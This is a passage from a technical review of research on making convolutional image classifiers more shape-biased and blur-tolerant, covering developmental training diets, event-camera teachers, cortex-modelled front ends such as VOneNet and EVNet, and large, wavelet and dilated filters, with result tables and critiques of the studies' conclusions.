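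IllusionBench, a test that does not use style transfer, gives further support. In its pictures, the parts of a scene, such as clouds or the buildings of a medieval village, form a large shape, such as a cat or a teapot. An ordinary ResNet-50 recognised the large shape in 8.7% of the pictures, one trained on repainted photographs in 14.3%, and the network trained on the developmental diet that favoured shape in 36.2%. Gemini 2.0 Flash, the best of the three general-purpose models tested, reached 21.2%. The diet-trained network still missed most of the shapes, which people recognise easily. But the results suggest that the developmental diet improves the use of global shape more than repainting does, even though both produce high scores on cue-conflict pictures.

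### Which part of the diet matters?

Lu and colleagues trained networks in which only some of the three limitations changed with age, to find out which of them raised shape bias. The table gives the main results for a ResNet-50.

| Abilities that develop during training | Shape bias |
|---|---|
| None | 34% |
| Acuity | 41% |
| Acuity and colour | 44% |
| Contrast sensitivity | 73% |
| All three | 85% |

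Contrast sensitivity alone accounted for most of the increase, while acuity, which earlier studies had focused on, added only 7 points alone. Lu and colleagues explain that strong coarse waves carry an object's overall structure, but weak coarse waves look more like uniform texture. Blur keeps both, whereas the threshold removes the weak ones.

The loss of fine detail may still matter. Fine detail in photographs is usually weak, so the threshold also removes much of it, though it keeps more of a strong fine pattern than blur would. Contrast sensitivity also matures more slowly than acuity, so the network spends longer on pictures with reduced contrast. The comparison is therefore partly between a short and a long period of training on altered pictures. Each result in the table comes from a single trained network, but the 32-point gap between acuity and contrast is probably too large to be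 chance.

In the ablation, development of acuity alone barely changed shape bias, but it helped the network recognise pictures with motion or defocus blur. It helped little with noise or bad weather, for which contrast sensitivity helped more. As blur increased, the accuracy of the network with all three limitations fell at roughly the same rate as that of 20 people from Jang and Tong's 2021 study. At the highest strengths of noise, blur and weather, this network was about twice as accurate as the ordinary network.

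To test whether order matters, Lu and colleagues trained another network with the same levels of acuity, contrast and colour in a random order. This is a good control because both networks saw the same range of altered pictures. After the first 20 simulated months, the network trained in the natural order had a clearly higher shape bias, and it kept this lead. The result is evidence that starting with poor sight increases shape bias, but not that it improves tolerance of blur, the main measure in the earlier blurry-to-clear studies.

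Lu and colleagues also randomly blurred some pictures throughout training as part of the usual alterations, for both the ordinary networks and those on the diet. This may have helped prevent the forgetting that Jang and Tong saw. It can't explain the higher shape bias, because a network trained without this random blur had a similar bias.

### Learning from an event camera

Another approach leaves the training photographs unchanged and adds a second network as a teacher. In *The Shape of Events*, Kihara, Yasuki and Taki (2026) used a ResNet-34 teacher trained on event-camera recordings of ImageNet photographs shown on a monitor. Each pixel in an event camera sends a signal only when its brightness changes, so a plain wall produces no signal, while the edge of a moving object produces a strong one.

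The student was another ResNet-34, which saw the ordinary photographs. It learned by distillation, in which a student imitates the probabilities that a teacher gives to all the classes as well as learning the correct labels. Training reduced the error

E = (1 − α) · E_label + α · T² · E_teacher

E_label measures how far the student's answer is from the correct label, and E_teacher measures how far its probabilities are from the teacher's. The temperature T makes the probabilities more even, so the teacher's less likely answers also influence training. With α = 0.2 and T = 3, the label error has a weight of 0.8 and the teacher error 1.8.

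Kihara and colleagues compared this method with several others on the same architecture, including one that used a teacher trained on edge maps of the photographs.

| Training of ResNet-34 | ImageNet accuracy | Shape bias | Accuracy on sketches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs only | 73.9% | 21.2% | 23.7% |
| Event-camera teacher and labels | 69.7% | 37.5% | 28.1% |
| Event-camera teacher only | 53.5% | 48.7% | 24.5% |
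| Edge-map teacher and labels | 71.1% | 27.0% | 27.9% |
| Photographs and repainted photographs | 72.2% | 42.8% | 30.8% |
| Random noise | 74.4% | 25.8% | 25.4% |
| Adversarial training | 66.0% | 57.2% | 21.3% |

The event-camera teacher raised shape bias by 16 points but lowered accuracy by 4. Adding repainted photographs to the training set gave better results on all three measures. Kihara and colleagues point out that the cue-conflict pictures also come from style transfer, which may favour a network trained on repainted photographs. But this can't explain that network's lead on sketches, which were not made by style transfer. Shape bias also depends heavily on leaving ordinary photographs out of training. In the table, the network trained on both kinds of picture had a shape bias of 42.8%, about half of what Geirhos and colleagues obtained from a ResNet-50 trained only on repainted ones.

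The event-camera teacher helped more when networks were reused for other tasks. Kihara and colleagues froze each network and trained one new layer on top of it for each of 19 tasks, such as classifying cars or chest X-rays. The student of the event-camera teacher scored an average of 1.6 points higher than the ordinary network, while the network trained with repainted photographs scored 0.9 points lower. The student also lost less accuracy than the ordinary network when the colours of a picture changed. However, the method can reduce ImageNet accuracy more in other architectures. In a ResNet-50, it lowered accuracy from 78.2% to 67.5%.

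A student network that learned from an event camera did only slightly better than the ordinary network under mild blur, and it could do worse under strong blur. Kihara and colleagues explain that the student relies on edges, which blur smooths away along with texture. The network that Mummadi and colleagues trained on edge maps had the same weakness.

### What blur training doesn't fix

Training on a mixture of blurred and sharp pictures largely solves networks' problem with blur, but Yoshihara and colleagues found that the resulting networks still differ from people in other ways, including in how well they recognize partly hidden objects. A test designed by other researchers divides a photograph into a grid and turns every other square grey, leaving the overall arrangement visible. People lose only a little accuracy on these pictures, but standard CNNs lose a great deal. Blur training made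 no difference, which suggests that a network can learn to use coarse features without learning to fill in an interrupted shape.

Blur tolerance also transfers poorly to objects that appear only sharp in the training pictures. Yoshihara and colleagues trained AlexNet on sharp and blurred pictures of 15 categories but only sharp pictures of a sixteenth. It then recognised 19% of the blurred pictures in that last category, about three times the rate expected by chance, compared with 78% in the others. Most of its mistakes were between similar categories, such as trucks classified as cars. When the researchers left out the blurred pictures for half of the categories, accuracy on blurred pictures from those categories fell to 5%, no better than guessing. Training a network to recognise blurred objects therefore requires blurred pictures of nearly all of them.

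The third difference is in recognising objects from fine contours. Yoshihara and colleagues subtracted a picture blurred with σ = 2 from the same picture blurred with σ = 1, leaving only a narrow band of fine detail. People could still recognise most objects from these thin lines, but the blur-trained networks did badly. Blur training had taught them to use coarse light and shade, but not to join many small edges into one large outline.

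The same gap appeared inside the networks. In people, later visual areas respond similarly to the fine-detail and blurred versions of an object, as if they had combined the two. In the convolutional layers of the blur-trained AlexNet, responses to the two versions had little in common. Even at the final output, the average correlation between responses to fine-detail and blurred pictures from the same category was below 0.3.

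An AlexNet trained on repainted photographs recognised the fine-detail pictures much as people did. Training on repainted photographs teaches a network to follow contours but can leave it more sensitive to blur, whereas training on blurred ones makes it tolerate blur but does little to teach it to follow contours.

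## Does a first stage modelled on the eye and early visual cortex help?

Some researchers fix a CNN's first stage using measurements of cells in monkeys' eyes and brains, instead of training it. They place this stage, called a front end, before a standard network and train only the layers behind it, with no need to change the training images. Most of these front ends make networks more robust to noise, but they help less with blur. Researchers have published shape-bias scores for only a few of them.

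### Gabor and difference-of-Gaussians filters

Neuroscientists describe the pattern that an angle-sensitive cell in the primary visual cortex (V1) prefers with a Gabor filter, a set of stripes that fades out under a bell curve:

G = exp(−x²/2σₓ² − y²/2σᵧ²) · cos(2πfx + φ)

Here x is the position across the stripes and y the position along them. The frequency f sets how fine the stripes are, φ shifts them sideways, and σₓ and σᵧ set the width of the bell curve in the x and y directions.

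A Gabor filter passes stripes close to its own angle and frequency and blocks the rest. For stripes at the right angle but with another frequency g, its response is about this share of its maximum:

exp(−2π²σₓ²(g − f)²)

This is the formula for Gaussian blur with the peak moved from zero to f. With σₓ = 5 pixels and f = 0.1, stripes that repeat every 10 pixels pass at full strength. Stripes that repeat every 20 pixels pass at 29% of full strength, and those that repeat every 5 pixels pass at 0.7%. An evenly lit wall produces almost no response.

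Most cells in the retina have no preferred angle, and neither do those in the lateral geniculate nucleus (LGN), which relays signals from the eye to the cortex. Light in the centre of such a cell's receptive field excites it and light in the surrounding ring suppresses it, or the other way round. The difference-of-Gaussians filter describes this with a narrow bell curve minus a wide one:

D = exp(−r²/a²) − k · exp(−r²/b²)

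Here r is the distance from the centre, a and b are the widths of the centre and surround, and k is the strength of the surround. With a = 2 pixels, b = 8 pixels and k = 1/16, the two curves cancel exactly where the image has uniform brightness. The filter then responds most to patterns that repeat about every 14 pixels, at any angle. Its response falls to 39% of that maximum for patterns that repeat every 40 pixels, and to 11% for those that repeat every 4. A weaker surround passes more of the coarse pattern.

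Neither filter separates shape from texture. A Gabor filter responds to the stripes of a tabby's coat as readily as to the edge of a chair leg, so any effect on shape bias must come from how later layers learn to use its output.

### Shortcut pixels

In *Hiding a plane with a pixel*, Malhotra, Evans and Bowers (2020) added to training pictures a single pixel that gave away the category. Standard CNNs learned to classify by the pixel instead of the object, while networks with fixed Gabor filters relied less on such clues. Baidya, Dapello and colleagues (2021) found that networks with these filters were also more robust to noise, in *Combining Different V1 Brain Model Variants to Improve Robustness to Image Corruptions*. Evans, Malhotra and Bowers (2022) found the same in *Biological convolutions improve DNN robustness to noise and generalisation*, along with accuracy gains of about 20% to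 35% on unfamiliar kinds of pictures.

The size of the filters probably explains part of this. A learned filter of 3 × 3 pixels can put nearly all its weight on one pixel, whereas a large Gabor filter spreads its weight over hundreds. But a network that is unaffected by a stray pixel may still classify an animal by its fur rather than its outline, so these results are not evidence of a human-like shape bias.

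### VOneNet, a model of V1

Dapello, Marques and colleagues (2020), in *Simulating a Primary Visual Cortex at the Front of CNNs Improves Robustness*, started from a correlation. They compared 30 CNNs with recordings from 102 cells in the V1 of monkeys. Networks that predicted the cells' responses better also withstood weak adversarial attacks better (correlation 0.85). The researchers then built VOneNet, which replaces a network's first block with a model of V1. A picture passes through it in four steps:

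1. **Gabor filters.** A bank of 512 filters slides over the picture, each using only the red, green or blue values. Dapello and colleagues drew the filters' angles, frequencies and sizes at random from the distributions that neuroscientists had measured in monkeys. The filters cover 25 × 25 pixels, compared with 7 × 7 in the first layer of ResNet-50.
2. **Simple and complex cells.** Half of the channels imitate simple cells, which replace negative responses with zero. The other half imitate complex cells, which combine two Gabor filters whose stripes are a quarter of a cycle apart. If the two responses are p and q, the output is √((p² + q²)/2).
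3. **Noise.** The front end adds random noise to each response, during both training and testing. The variance of the noise equals the response, as is roughly true of the number of electrical spikes from a real V1 cell.
4. **Compression.** A trained layer reduces the 512 maps to the 64 that the rest of ResNet-50 expects.

Simple and complex cells respond differently when stripes move. Suppose p = 3 and q = 4, so a complex cell's output is about 3.5. If the stripes move by a quarter of a cycle, p becomes −4 and q becomes 3. The complex cell's output stays the same, but the output of a simple cell using p falls from 3 to zero.

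The noise is proportionally larger for weak responses. A response of 4 has noise with a standard deviation of 2, half the response, while a response of 0.25 has noise with a standard deviation of 0.5, twice the response.

With this front end, ResNet-50's accuracy on undamaged ImageNet photographs fell from 75.6% to 71.7%. In *Empirical Advocacy of Bio-inspired Models for Robust Image Recognition* (2022), Machiraju, Choung and colleagues later ran their own test of VOneNet on ImageNet-C, the standard set of damaged photographs. The table gives accuracy from both studies.

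| Damage | ResNet-50, Dapello | VOneNet, Dapello | ResNet-50, Machiraju | VOneNet, Machiraju |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise (average of three kinds) | 27.3% | 33.3% | 28.8% | 31.8% |
| Defocus blur | 38.8% | 37.8% | 35.5% | 34.3% |
| Motion blur | 37.9% | 37.4% | 36.4% | 34.7% |
| Zoom blur | 34.5% | 34.0% | 36.3% | 34.3% |
| Glass blur | 26.1% | 35.7% | 25.5% | 32.9% |
| Fog | 43.6% | 30.1% | 43.4% | 30.4% |
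| Low contrast | 38.8% | 28.5% | 36.0% | 27.5% |
| Pixelation | 47.0% | 63.3% | 45.6% | 58.4% |
| All 15 kinds | 38.8% | 40.0% | 38.1% | 38.2% |

VOneNet was clearly more robust to noise in both studies. Dapello and colleagues also report better accuracy on blur, but the gain comes entirely from glass blur, and accuracy fell slightly on the other three kinds. Glass blur jumbles neighbouring pixels as well as smoothing them, so the front end may help with the jumbling more than with the loss of detail.

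The losses on fog and low contrast probably come from the added noise. Both weaken the filters' responses, and this type of noise disrupts weak responses most. When Dapello and colleagues trained a version without noise, accuracy rose by 12 percentage points on fog and 10 on low contrast, almost back to ResNet-50's level. But this version also lost most of the network's resistance to adversarial attacks. Its accuracy under attack was about 20%, down from 51.1% with noise, compared with 16.4% for ResNet-50.

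Machiraju and colleagues' figures show that VOneNet handled fog and low contrast better than adversarially trained networks but much worse than an ordinary ResNet-50. For VOneNet, this contradicts their conclusion that networks inspired by biology handle both very well.

### Coarse filters help with blur

For blur, the choice of filter frequencies matters more than whether the network includes a model of V1. Dapello and colleagues treated a picture 224 pixels wide as covering 8 degrees of the visual field, so a filter tuned to 2 cycles per degree responds most strongly to stripes that repeat every 14 pixels. When they left out all filters tuned to finer stripes, accuracy rose on every kind of blur, by between 3.7 points for motion blur and 11.5 for glass blur. It also rose by about 7 points on noise, but fell by 4.7 points on undamaged photographs and 9.5 on fog.

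This works because blur removes much less contrast from coarse detail than from fine detail. According to the formula for Gaussian blur, a blur of σ = 2 pixels leaves 67% of the contrast at 2 cycles per degree, but only 4% at 5.6, the upper limit of VOneNet's original filters. So a network that has learned to use the coarse filters still receives most of its usual signal from a blurred picture.

Baidya and colleagues studied this trade-off by putting different Gabor banks in front of a ResNet-18. They used Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes of 64 × 64 pixel images. The noise and blur columns show averages over the three kinds of noise and four kinds of blur in Tiny ImageNet-C, a small version of ImageNet-C.

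| First stage | Undamaged | Noise | Blur |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary learned filters | 58.9% | 21.6% | 17.9% |
| Gabor filters, full range | 52.3% | 29.3% | 19.5% |
| Coarse only (below 2 cycles per degree) | 39.0% | 31.3% | 33.5% |
| Medium only (2 to 5.6) | 49.3% | 31.4% | 31.4% |
| Fine only (above 5.6) | 54.6% | 26.2% | 16.6% |

Coarse filters nearly doubled accuracy on blurred pictures but reduced accuracy on sharp ones by a third. Medium filters were a better compromise: they improved accuracy on blurred pictures almost as much, with half the loss on sharp ones. Even that loss is large compared with the effect of training on blurred photographs, which Jang and Tong found reduced performance very little.

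To avoid the trade-off, Baidya and colleagues averaged the outputs of eight networks with different V1 front ends. This ensemble scored 59.3% on undamaged pictures, matching a single ResNet-18, and 27.0% on blurred ones. Eight ordinary ResNet-18s combined in the same way scored 62.9% on undamaged pictures and 19.6% on blurred ones. The front ends therefore still lowered accuracy on undamaged pictures, but the higher score under blur shows that the variety of filters helped and not just the number of networks.

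Running eight networks takes a lot of computation, so the researchers also trained single networks to imitate the group. The best of these kept nearly all of ResNet-18's accuracy on undamaged pictures but lost most of the group's advantage on blurred ones, where its accuracy was only 19.5%.

### Must the filters match the cortex?

Barbulescu, Marques and Oliveira (2023), in *Matching the Neuronal Representations of V1 is Necessary to Improve Robustness*, compared two V1 front ends that differed only in how their Gabor filters were chosen. In one, the filters' properties followed the distributions measured in monkeys. In the other, each property was drawn uniformly and independently from the same range. Both used a ResNet-18 and Tiny ImageNet, without added noise.

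On damaged pictures, the network with the measured distributions was on average 7.9% more accurate, in relative terms, than an ordinary ResNet-18. The network with evenly drawn filters was 8.7% less accurate than the one with the measured distributions. The measured distributions gave better results on all 15 kinds of damage, including the four blurs.

The two banks had similar numbers of filters for fine stripes, so the better one did not simply remove more fine detail. They differed in how they combined frequency and size. Drawing the two independently produces some filters that are both very small and tuned to very fine stripes, a combination rare in V1. In these pictures, for example, a filter tuned to 8 cycles per degree with a bell curve a tenth of a cycle wide has a σ of 0.4 pixels, so it responds to little more than one pixel. Such filters respond strongly, and Barbulescu and colleagues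 found that the parts of the bank with the most influence on later layers differed between the two networks.

The experiment shows that the mixture of filters matters, but the word "necessary" in the title is too strong. Baidya and colleagues' bank of medium filters leaves out much of the range found in V1, yet it was more robust than the full bank to noise and blur. The effect also seems smaller on larger images. When Dapello and colleagues sampled VOneNet's filters evenly, average accuracy on ImageNet-C fell by only 1.1 points, although that was nearly all of VOneNet's advantage over ResNet-50.

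### Adding the retina

The retina and LGN process an image before it reaches V1. Piper, Oliveira and Marques (2024), in *Explicitly Modeling Pre-Cortical Vision with a Neuro-Inspired Front-End Improves CNN Robustness*, built a front end that models this processing. They called a network with only this front end RetinaNet. Their EVNet (Early Vision Network) passes the front end's output to VOneNet's Gabor filters.

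The first operation is light adaptation. From each pixel value v, the front end subtracts the average brightness m of a wide surrounding area, then divides by it:

adapted value = (v − m) / m

A pixel of 120 in an area that averages 100 becomes 0.2. If the light is halved, the pixel is 60 and the average 50, and the result is still 0.2.

Difference-of-Gaussians filters then process the adapted picture in two pathways. One imitates midget cells, which have small receptive fields and compare red with green, green with red, and blue with yellow. The other imitates parasol cells, which have larger receptive fields and respond only to brightness. The model's midget cells respond most to stripes at 4.2 cycles per degree, and its parasol cells to stripes at 1.0.

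The parasol pathway also has contrast normalisation, which divides each response R by a measure of the contrast nearby:

normalised response = R / (0.3 + c)

Here c is the square root of a local average of the squared responses. If R and c are both 0.3, the result is 0.5. If both triple to 0.9, the result rises only to 0.75, so strong contrast has less effect than it would otherwise.

Piper and colleagues tested the front ends on Tiny ImageNet-C with two main networks. They left out VOneNet's added noise, so the results reflect only the filters and normalisation.

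| Network | Undamaged | Noise | Blur |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 58.0% | 21.5% | 16.9% |
| with V1 stage (VOneNet) | 57.4% | 25.3% | 17.5% |
| with retina stage (RetinaNet) | 57.6% | 24.5% | 18.2% |
| with both (EVNet) | 55.7% | 26.6% | 18.8% |
| VGG-16 | 45.1% | 19.6% | 12.5% |
| with V1 stage (VOneNet) | 43.1% | 20.5% | 12.6% |
| with retina stage (RetinaNet) | 43.7% | 21.2% | 13.8% |
| with both (EVNet) | 43.6% | 22.8% | 15.6% |

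Across all kinds of image damage, EVNet raised accuracy by a relative 18% with ResNet-18 and 21% with VGG-16. The retina stage alone raised it by 13% and 14%, respectively. Together, the two stages lowered accuracy on undamaged images by 2.3 and 1.5 points.

Blur was the category in which EVNet helped ResNet-18 least and VGG-16 most, with relative gains of about 11% and 25%. The two networks had identical front ends, so a front end's effect on blur depends on the layers behind it. Both gains were only 2 or 3 percentage points in absolute terms, and even the better network recognised fewer than one in five blurred pictures. Piper and colleagues did not measure shape bias in this study.

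### Shape bias in the later EVNet

In a later study, *Explicitly Modeling Subcortical Vision with a Neuro-Inspired Front-End Improves CNN Robustness* (Piper, Oliveira and Marques, 2025), the same researchers moved to full-size ImageNet pictures and a ResNet-50. They adjusted the early stage so that its responses to moving stripes approximated six measured properties of LGN cells, and added noise at both stages. This time they also measured shape bias on the cue-conflict pictures and removed parts of the front end one at a time.

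| Network | Shape bias | Noise | Blur | Undamaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 18.8% | 29.2% | 34.6% | 75.4% |
| VOneNet | 31.6% | 35.9% | 34.8% | 72.9% |
| EVNet | 48.9% | 39.6% | 37.5% | 70.4% |
| EVNet without colour pathway | 77.8% | 42.7% | 26.8% | 60.7% |
| EVNet without brightness pathway | 49.9% | 41.1% | 37.7% | 70.3% |
| EVNet without light adaptation | 70.0% | 35.2% | 37.9% | 69.8% |
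| EVNet without contrast normalisation | 48.0% | 39.2% | 37.6% | 70.7% |
| EVNet without V1 stage | not reported | 41.2% | 37.4% | 71.6% |

VOneNet raised shape bias by 13 points and accuracy on noisy pictures by 7, but hardly improved accuracy on blurred ones. EVNet improved all three, but its accuracy on undamaged photographs fell by 5 points. Its gain on blur seems to come from the stage before V1, because removing the V1 stage made hardly any difference. Piper and colleagues also put the front end before two other CNNs, EfficientNet-B0 and CORnet-Z. Accuracy under blur rose by 4 points and 1 point respectively, but accuracy on undamaged photographs fell by 7 and 9 points.

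Making the front end more like the biological visual system did not always make the network more robust. Removing EVNet's brightness pathway made its V1 stage less like the real V1, especially in how responses change with the size of a pattern, but the network was just as robust and had the same shape bias.

The version without the colour pathway is the clearest case of higher shape bias coming with lower tolerance of blur. It had no colour information and only the coarser of the two sets of filters. Its shape bias of 77.8% is close to that of a ResNet-50 trained on repainted photographs, but it was much less accurate on blurred pictures than the ordinary ResNet-50. Its lower accuracy in general doesn't fully explain this, because under blur it kept 44% of its accuracy on undamaged pictures, compared with 46% for the ordinary ResNet-50 and 53% for the full EVNet.

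Removing light adaptation raised the shape bias score from 48.9% to 70.0% and left accuracy on blurred pictures almost unchanged. It is unclear why light adaptation lowers shape bias.

The higher shape bias may also overstate how well EVNet recognises shapes. Piper and colleagues report only the ratio, not the separate shares of shape and texture answers. On black-and-white sketches, which contain little texture, EVNet scored 22.7% and ResNet-50 23.3%. EVNet did much better than ResNet-50 on photographs converted into coloured-pencil drawings (33.9% compared with 20.9%), so its advantage depends on the kind of drawing.

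### Front ends and better training

The 2025 study also combined the front ends with PRIME, a training method that applies random mixtures of transformations to the pictures. Each network first trained normally, then for another 50 passes with PRIME.

| Network trained with PRIME | Undamaged | All 15 kinds of damage | Adversarial attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 76.0% | 52.6% | 14.3% |
| VOneNet | 74.0% | 53.4% | 28.7% |
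| EVNet | 72.0% | 53.2% | 30.7% |

PRIME alone raised ResNet-50's accuracy on damaged pictures by more than 13 points without lowering it on undamaged ones. Adding a front end raised accuracy on damaged pictures by less than one more point and lowered it on undamaged ones by 2 to 4 points. The front ends still made a large difference only against adversarial attacks. Piper and colleagues averaged these results over all kinds of damage and did not report shape bias for the PRIME networks, so a front end might still help with blur or shape bias.

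## Does letting the network take in more of the image at once help?

Front ends modelled on the eye and cortex change how a network filters each small region of a picture, but not how easily later layers can combine distant regions. Global shape depends on parts that lie far apart, such as a cat's ears and tail, so some researchers have tried to give networks a wider view by using larger filters, filters with gaps, and attention between distant patches. A wider view tends to raise shape bias but has done little to reduce sensitivity to blur. The networks that are best at recognising how parts are arranged were also trained on far more pictures than an ordinary CNN, so their wide view may not be the main reason they do well.

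### Theoretical and effective receptive fields

For a stack of n convolutional layers whose filters are k pixels wide and move one pixel at a time, the receptive field has a width of

1 + n · (k − 1) · d

Here d is the dilation, the spacing between the pixels that a filter reads. An ordinary filter has d = 1, so three layers of 3 × 3 filters cover 1 + 3 · 2 = 7 pixels across. With d = 3, each filter still has nine weights but reads only every third pixel, and the same three layers cover 19 pixels across.

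This is the theoretical receptive field, which includes every pixel that can affect a unit at all. ResNet-50's is already wider than the photograph, so a lack of theoretical width can't be what stops it from using global shape. Luo, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, studied the effective receptive field, the area whose pixels have more than a negligible influence. They measured a pixel's influence by how much the unit's output changes when the pixel changes slightly. If all the weights are equal, the bell curve that this influence follows has a standard deviation of

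√(n · (k² − 1) / 12)

A dilation factor of d multiplies this by d. The theoretical width of the receptive field grows in proportion to the number of layers, but the effective width grows only with the square root of that number.

| Layers | Theoretical width | Standard deviation of influence |
|---|---|---|
| Three of 3 × 3 | 7 pixels | 1.4 pixels |
| Three of 3 × 3, dilation 3 | 19 pixels | 4.2 pixels |
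| Fifteen of 3 × 3 | 31 pixels | 3.2 pixels |
| Sixty of 3 × 3 | 121 pixels | 6.3 pixels |
| One of 31 × 31 | 31 pixels | 8.9 pixels |

A single large filter thus spreads its influence more widely than 60 layers of small ones. Real networks have unequal weights and usually shrink their maps, but they show the same gap between theoretical and effective fields. Luo and colleagues trained a ResNet to label every pixel in street scenes. Its theoretical field was 505 pixels wide, but its effective field was about 100 pixels wide before training and 150 after. This growth suggests that a wider view helped with the task.

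### Filters up to 31 × 31

In *Scaling Up Your Kernels to 31x31*, Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2022) built a CNN called RepLKNet around large filters. An ordinary convolutional filter has separate weights for each input map, so a layer of 31 × 31 filters with 256 input and 256 output maps would need 63 million weights. RepLKNet applies one filter to each map separately, which needs about 246,000 weights, and then mixes the maps with 1 × 1 filters. Enlarging all the single-map filters from 3 × 3 to between 13 × 13 and 31 × 31 therefore added only 10% to the network's weights and 19% to its computation.

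Large filters work badly without some way to preserve fine detail. When Ding and colleagues put 13 × 13 filters into a small network without shortcuts (connections that carry a layer's input past it unchanged), ImageNet accuracy fell from 68.7% to 54.0%. With shortcuts, accuracy rose slightly, from 71.8% to 72.5%. It reached 73.2% when they also trained a 3 × 3 filter alongside each large one and added the two together afterwards. RepLKNet uses both techniques, so it combines a wide view with a narrow one.

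The researchers compared effective receptive fields by finding the smallest central area that held half of all pixel influence in pictures 1,024 pixels wide. This area covered 3.2% of the picture for ResNet-101 and 3.9% for ResNet-152, so 51 more layers made little difference. For RepLKNet, it covered 30% with 13 × 13 filters and 43% with the largest filters. The researchers first took the logarithm of each pixel's influence, which makes weak pixels count for more, so these figures are better for comparing networks than for judging how much of a picture each one uses.

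On the cue-conflict pictures, the RepLKNet with the largest filters had a much higher shape bias than a version with 3 × 3 filters, which scored almost the same as ResNet-152. The large-filter network also scored higher than Swin, a transformer whose attention covers only a small window at a time. Ding and colleagues conclude that shape bias depends more on the effective receptive field than on the choice between convolution and attention. The comparison between the two RepLKNets is the most informative because they have the same layout, but training may explain part of the difference in their scores. Every network in the main comparison of filter sizes trained for 120 passes through ImageNet, while the large-filter network in the shape-bias test trained for 300. Hermann and colleagues had found that longer training can also raise shape bias.

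*UniRepLKNet* (2023), a later network with large filters, made 20% more of its decisions by shape than RepLKNet. Both were trained on the larger ImageNet collection of about 22,000 classes.

A wider view barely improved ordinary classification. ImageNet accuracy rose from 82.1% with 3 × 3 filters to 83.0% with 13 × 13, and only to 83.1% with the largest. This fits Brendel and Bethge's finding that small patches are almost enough to classify ImageNet. But in a task that requires outlining every object in a scene, the score kept rising with filter size, from 46.1 to 49.2.

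### Wavelet convolutions

*Wavelet Convolutions for Large Receptive Fields* (Finder, Amoyal and colleagues, 2024) describes a layer that widens the network's view with far fewer weights. The layer first applies the Haar wavelet transform, which replaces each block of 2 × 2 values with four new ones. The first is half the block's sum, and the other three measure the differences between its left and right columns, its top and bottom rows, and its two diagonals. A block with 10 and 6 in both rows becomes 16, 4, 0 and 0, because only its columns differ.

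The half-sums form a coarse map half as wide as the original, and the layer applies the transform again to that map. After two rounds, each coarse value represents a 4 × 4 block of original values, so a 3 × 3 filter on the coarse map covers a 12 × 12 area with nine weights. The layer applies small filters to the coarse and fine maps at every level, reverses the transform and adds the results. With three levels of 3 × 3 filters, the layer covers a 24 × 24 area using 117 weights per feature map, compared with 576 for a full 24 × 24 filter.

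Finder and colleagues put these layers into three sizes of ConvNeXt, a 2022 CNN that normally uses 7 × 7 filters, and trained each network on ImageNet for 300 passes.

| Network | Shape bias | ImageNet accuracy | Pictures per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt, tiny | 21.7% | 82.1% | 977 |
| with wavelet layers | 29.2% | 82.5% | 653 |
| ConvNeXt, small | 21.2% | 83.1% | 566 |
| with wavelet layers | 32.9% | 83.6% | 385 |
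| ConvNeXt, base | 24.5% | 83.8% | 372 |
| with wavelet layers | 35.3% | 84.1% | 260 |

Shape bias rose by 8 to 12 percentage points. Accuracy on ordinary photographs also rose slightly, whereas many kinds of retraining lower it. The wavelet networks processed about a third fewer pictures per second, which Finder and colleagues attribute to an unoptimised implementation. Even the best wavelet network relied on texture in almost two-thirds of its decisions.

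The networks improved only slightly on blurred pictures. Averaged over the four blurs in ImageNet-C, the error rate fell from 52.8% to 51.7% for the tiny network and from 47.0% to 45.6% for the base one. Most of the improvement came from glass and zoom blur in the tiny network, and from motion and zoom blur in the base one. Under defocus blur, the tiny network's error rose from 50.4% to 50.9%, and the base network's fell from 46.0% to 45.7%.

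Finder and colleagues attribute the higher shape bias to the layer's emphasis on low frequencies. But if the networks had come to depend on coarse information, they should have improved clearly under defocus, which preserves that information. The layer both widens the view and adds coarse maps, so the experiment can't show which change raised shape bias.

### Filters with gaps

Dilation widens a filter without adding weights, but the filter skips the values between the points it reads. With a dilation of 3, the filter reads the same point in every cycle of a pattern that repeats every three positions, so it responds as if the pattern were uniform. Ding and colleagues tested the effect in the same small network. Filters of 9 × 9 gave an ImageNet accuracy of 72.7%, while 3 × 3 filters dilated to cover the same area gave 57.2%. At a width of 13, the figures were 72.5% and 51.2%.

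Iwata and Okuda (2024), in *Quantifying Shape and Texture Biases for Enhancing Transfer Learning*, trained versions of ResNeXt-50, a relative of ResNet-50, with larger or more dilated filters. ImageNet accuracy fell as either filter size or dilation increased. However, the modified networks could do better than the original on sketches, cartoons and other pictures with little texture.

*Quantifying and Inducing Shape Bias in CNNs via Max-Pool Dilation* (Sawada, Iwata and Okuda, 2026) compared one of these dilated networks, whose 3 × 3 filters all had a dilation of 3, with an ordinary ResNeXt-50 on six small image datasets. The researchers froze both networks and trained only a new final layer for each dataset.

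They also tried a simpler change to the ordinary network, leaving its filters as they were and dilating only its max pooling. Each pooling window then covered a wider area, with gaps between the points it sampled.

To predict which collections would benefit, they smoothed every picture to flatten small variations in brightness while keeping strong edges, then measured its similarity to the original. A similarity near 1 means the picture had little texture.

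| Pictures | Similarity after smoothing | Ordinary network | Dilated filters | Dilated max pooling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sketches | 0.999 | 54.5% | 57.6% | 53.6% |
| Silhouettes | 0.989 | 92.9% | 95.0% | 93.4% |
| Anime faces | 0.821 | 70.8% | 75.1% | 69.2% |
| Traffic signs | 0.810 | 84.7% | 85.8% | 86.4% |
| Textures | 0.709 | 46.6% | 46.8% | 42.9% |
| Dog breeds | 0.699 | 71.5% | 45.0% | 58.7% |

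Dilated filters raised accuracy by 3.1 points on sketches but lowered it by 26.5 points on dog breeds. Many breeds have similar outlines and differ in their coats and small facial features, so a network that skips fine detail loses information it needs to tell them apart. Texture is a legitimate and important cue for this task, and a person telling similar terriers apart would look at the coat too.

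However, the dilated network did no worse than the ordinary one on the collection of textures, so it may lack fine detail in particular rather than texture in general. Also, the dog photographs come from ImageNet, where Iwata and Okuda had already found that dilation lowers accuracy. The loss on dogs therefore partly repeats their result, though 26.5 points is large.

Dilated max pooling slightly raised accuracy on silhouettes and traffic signs, slightly lowered it on sketches and anime faces, and lowered it by 12.8 points on dogs. Sawada and colleagues attribute these changes to a wider view and a stronger shape bias, but they didn't measure shape bias on cue-conflict pictures. A standard ResNeXt-50 has only one max-pooling layer, near the start, and dilating it adds just 4 pixels to the theoretical receptive field. More likely, accuracy fell because the later filters, which the researchers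 had frozen, received feature maps unlike those they had learned from.

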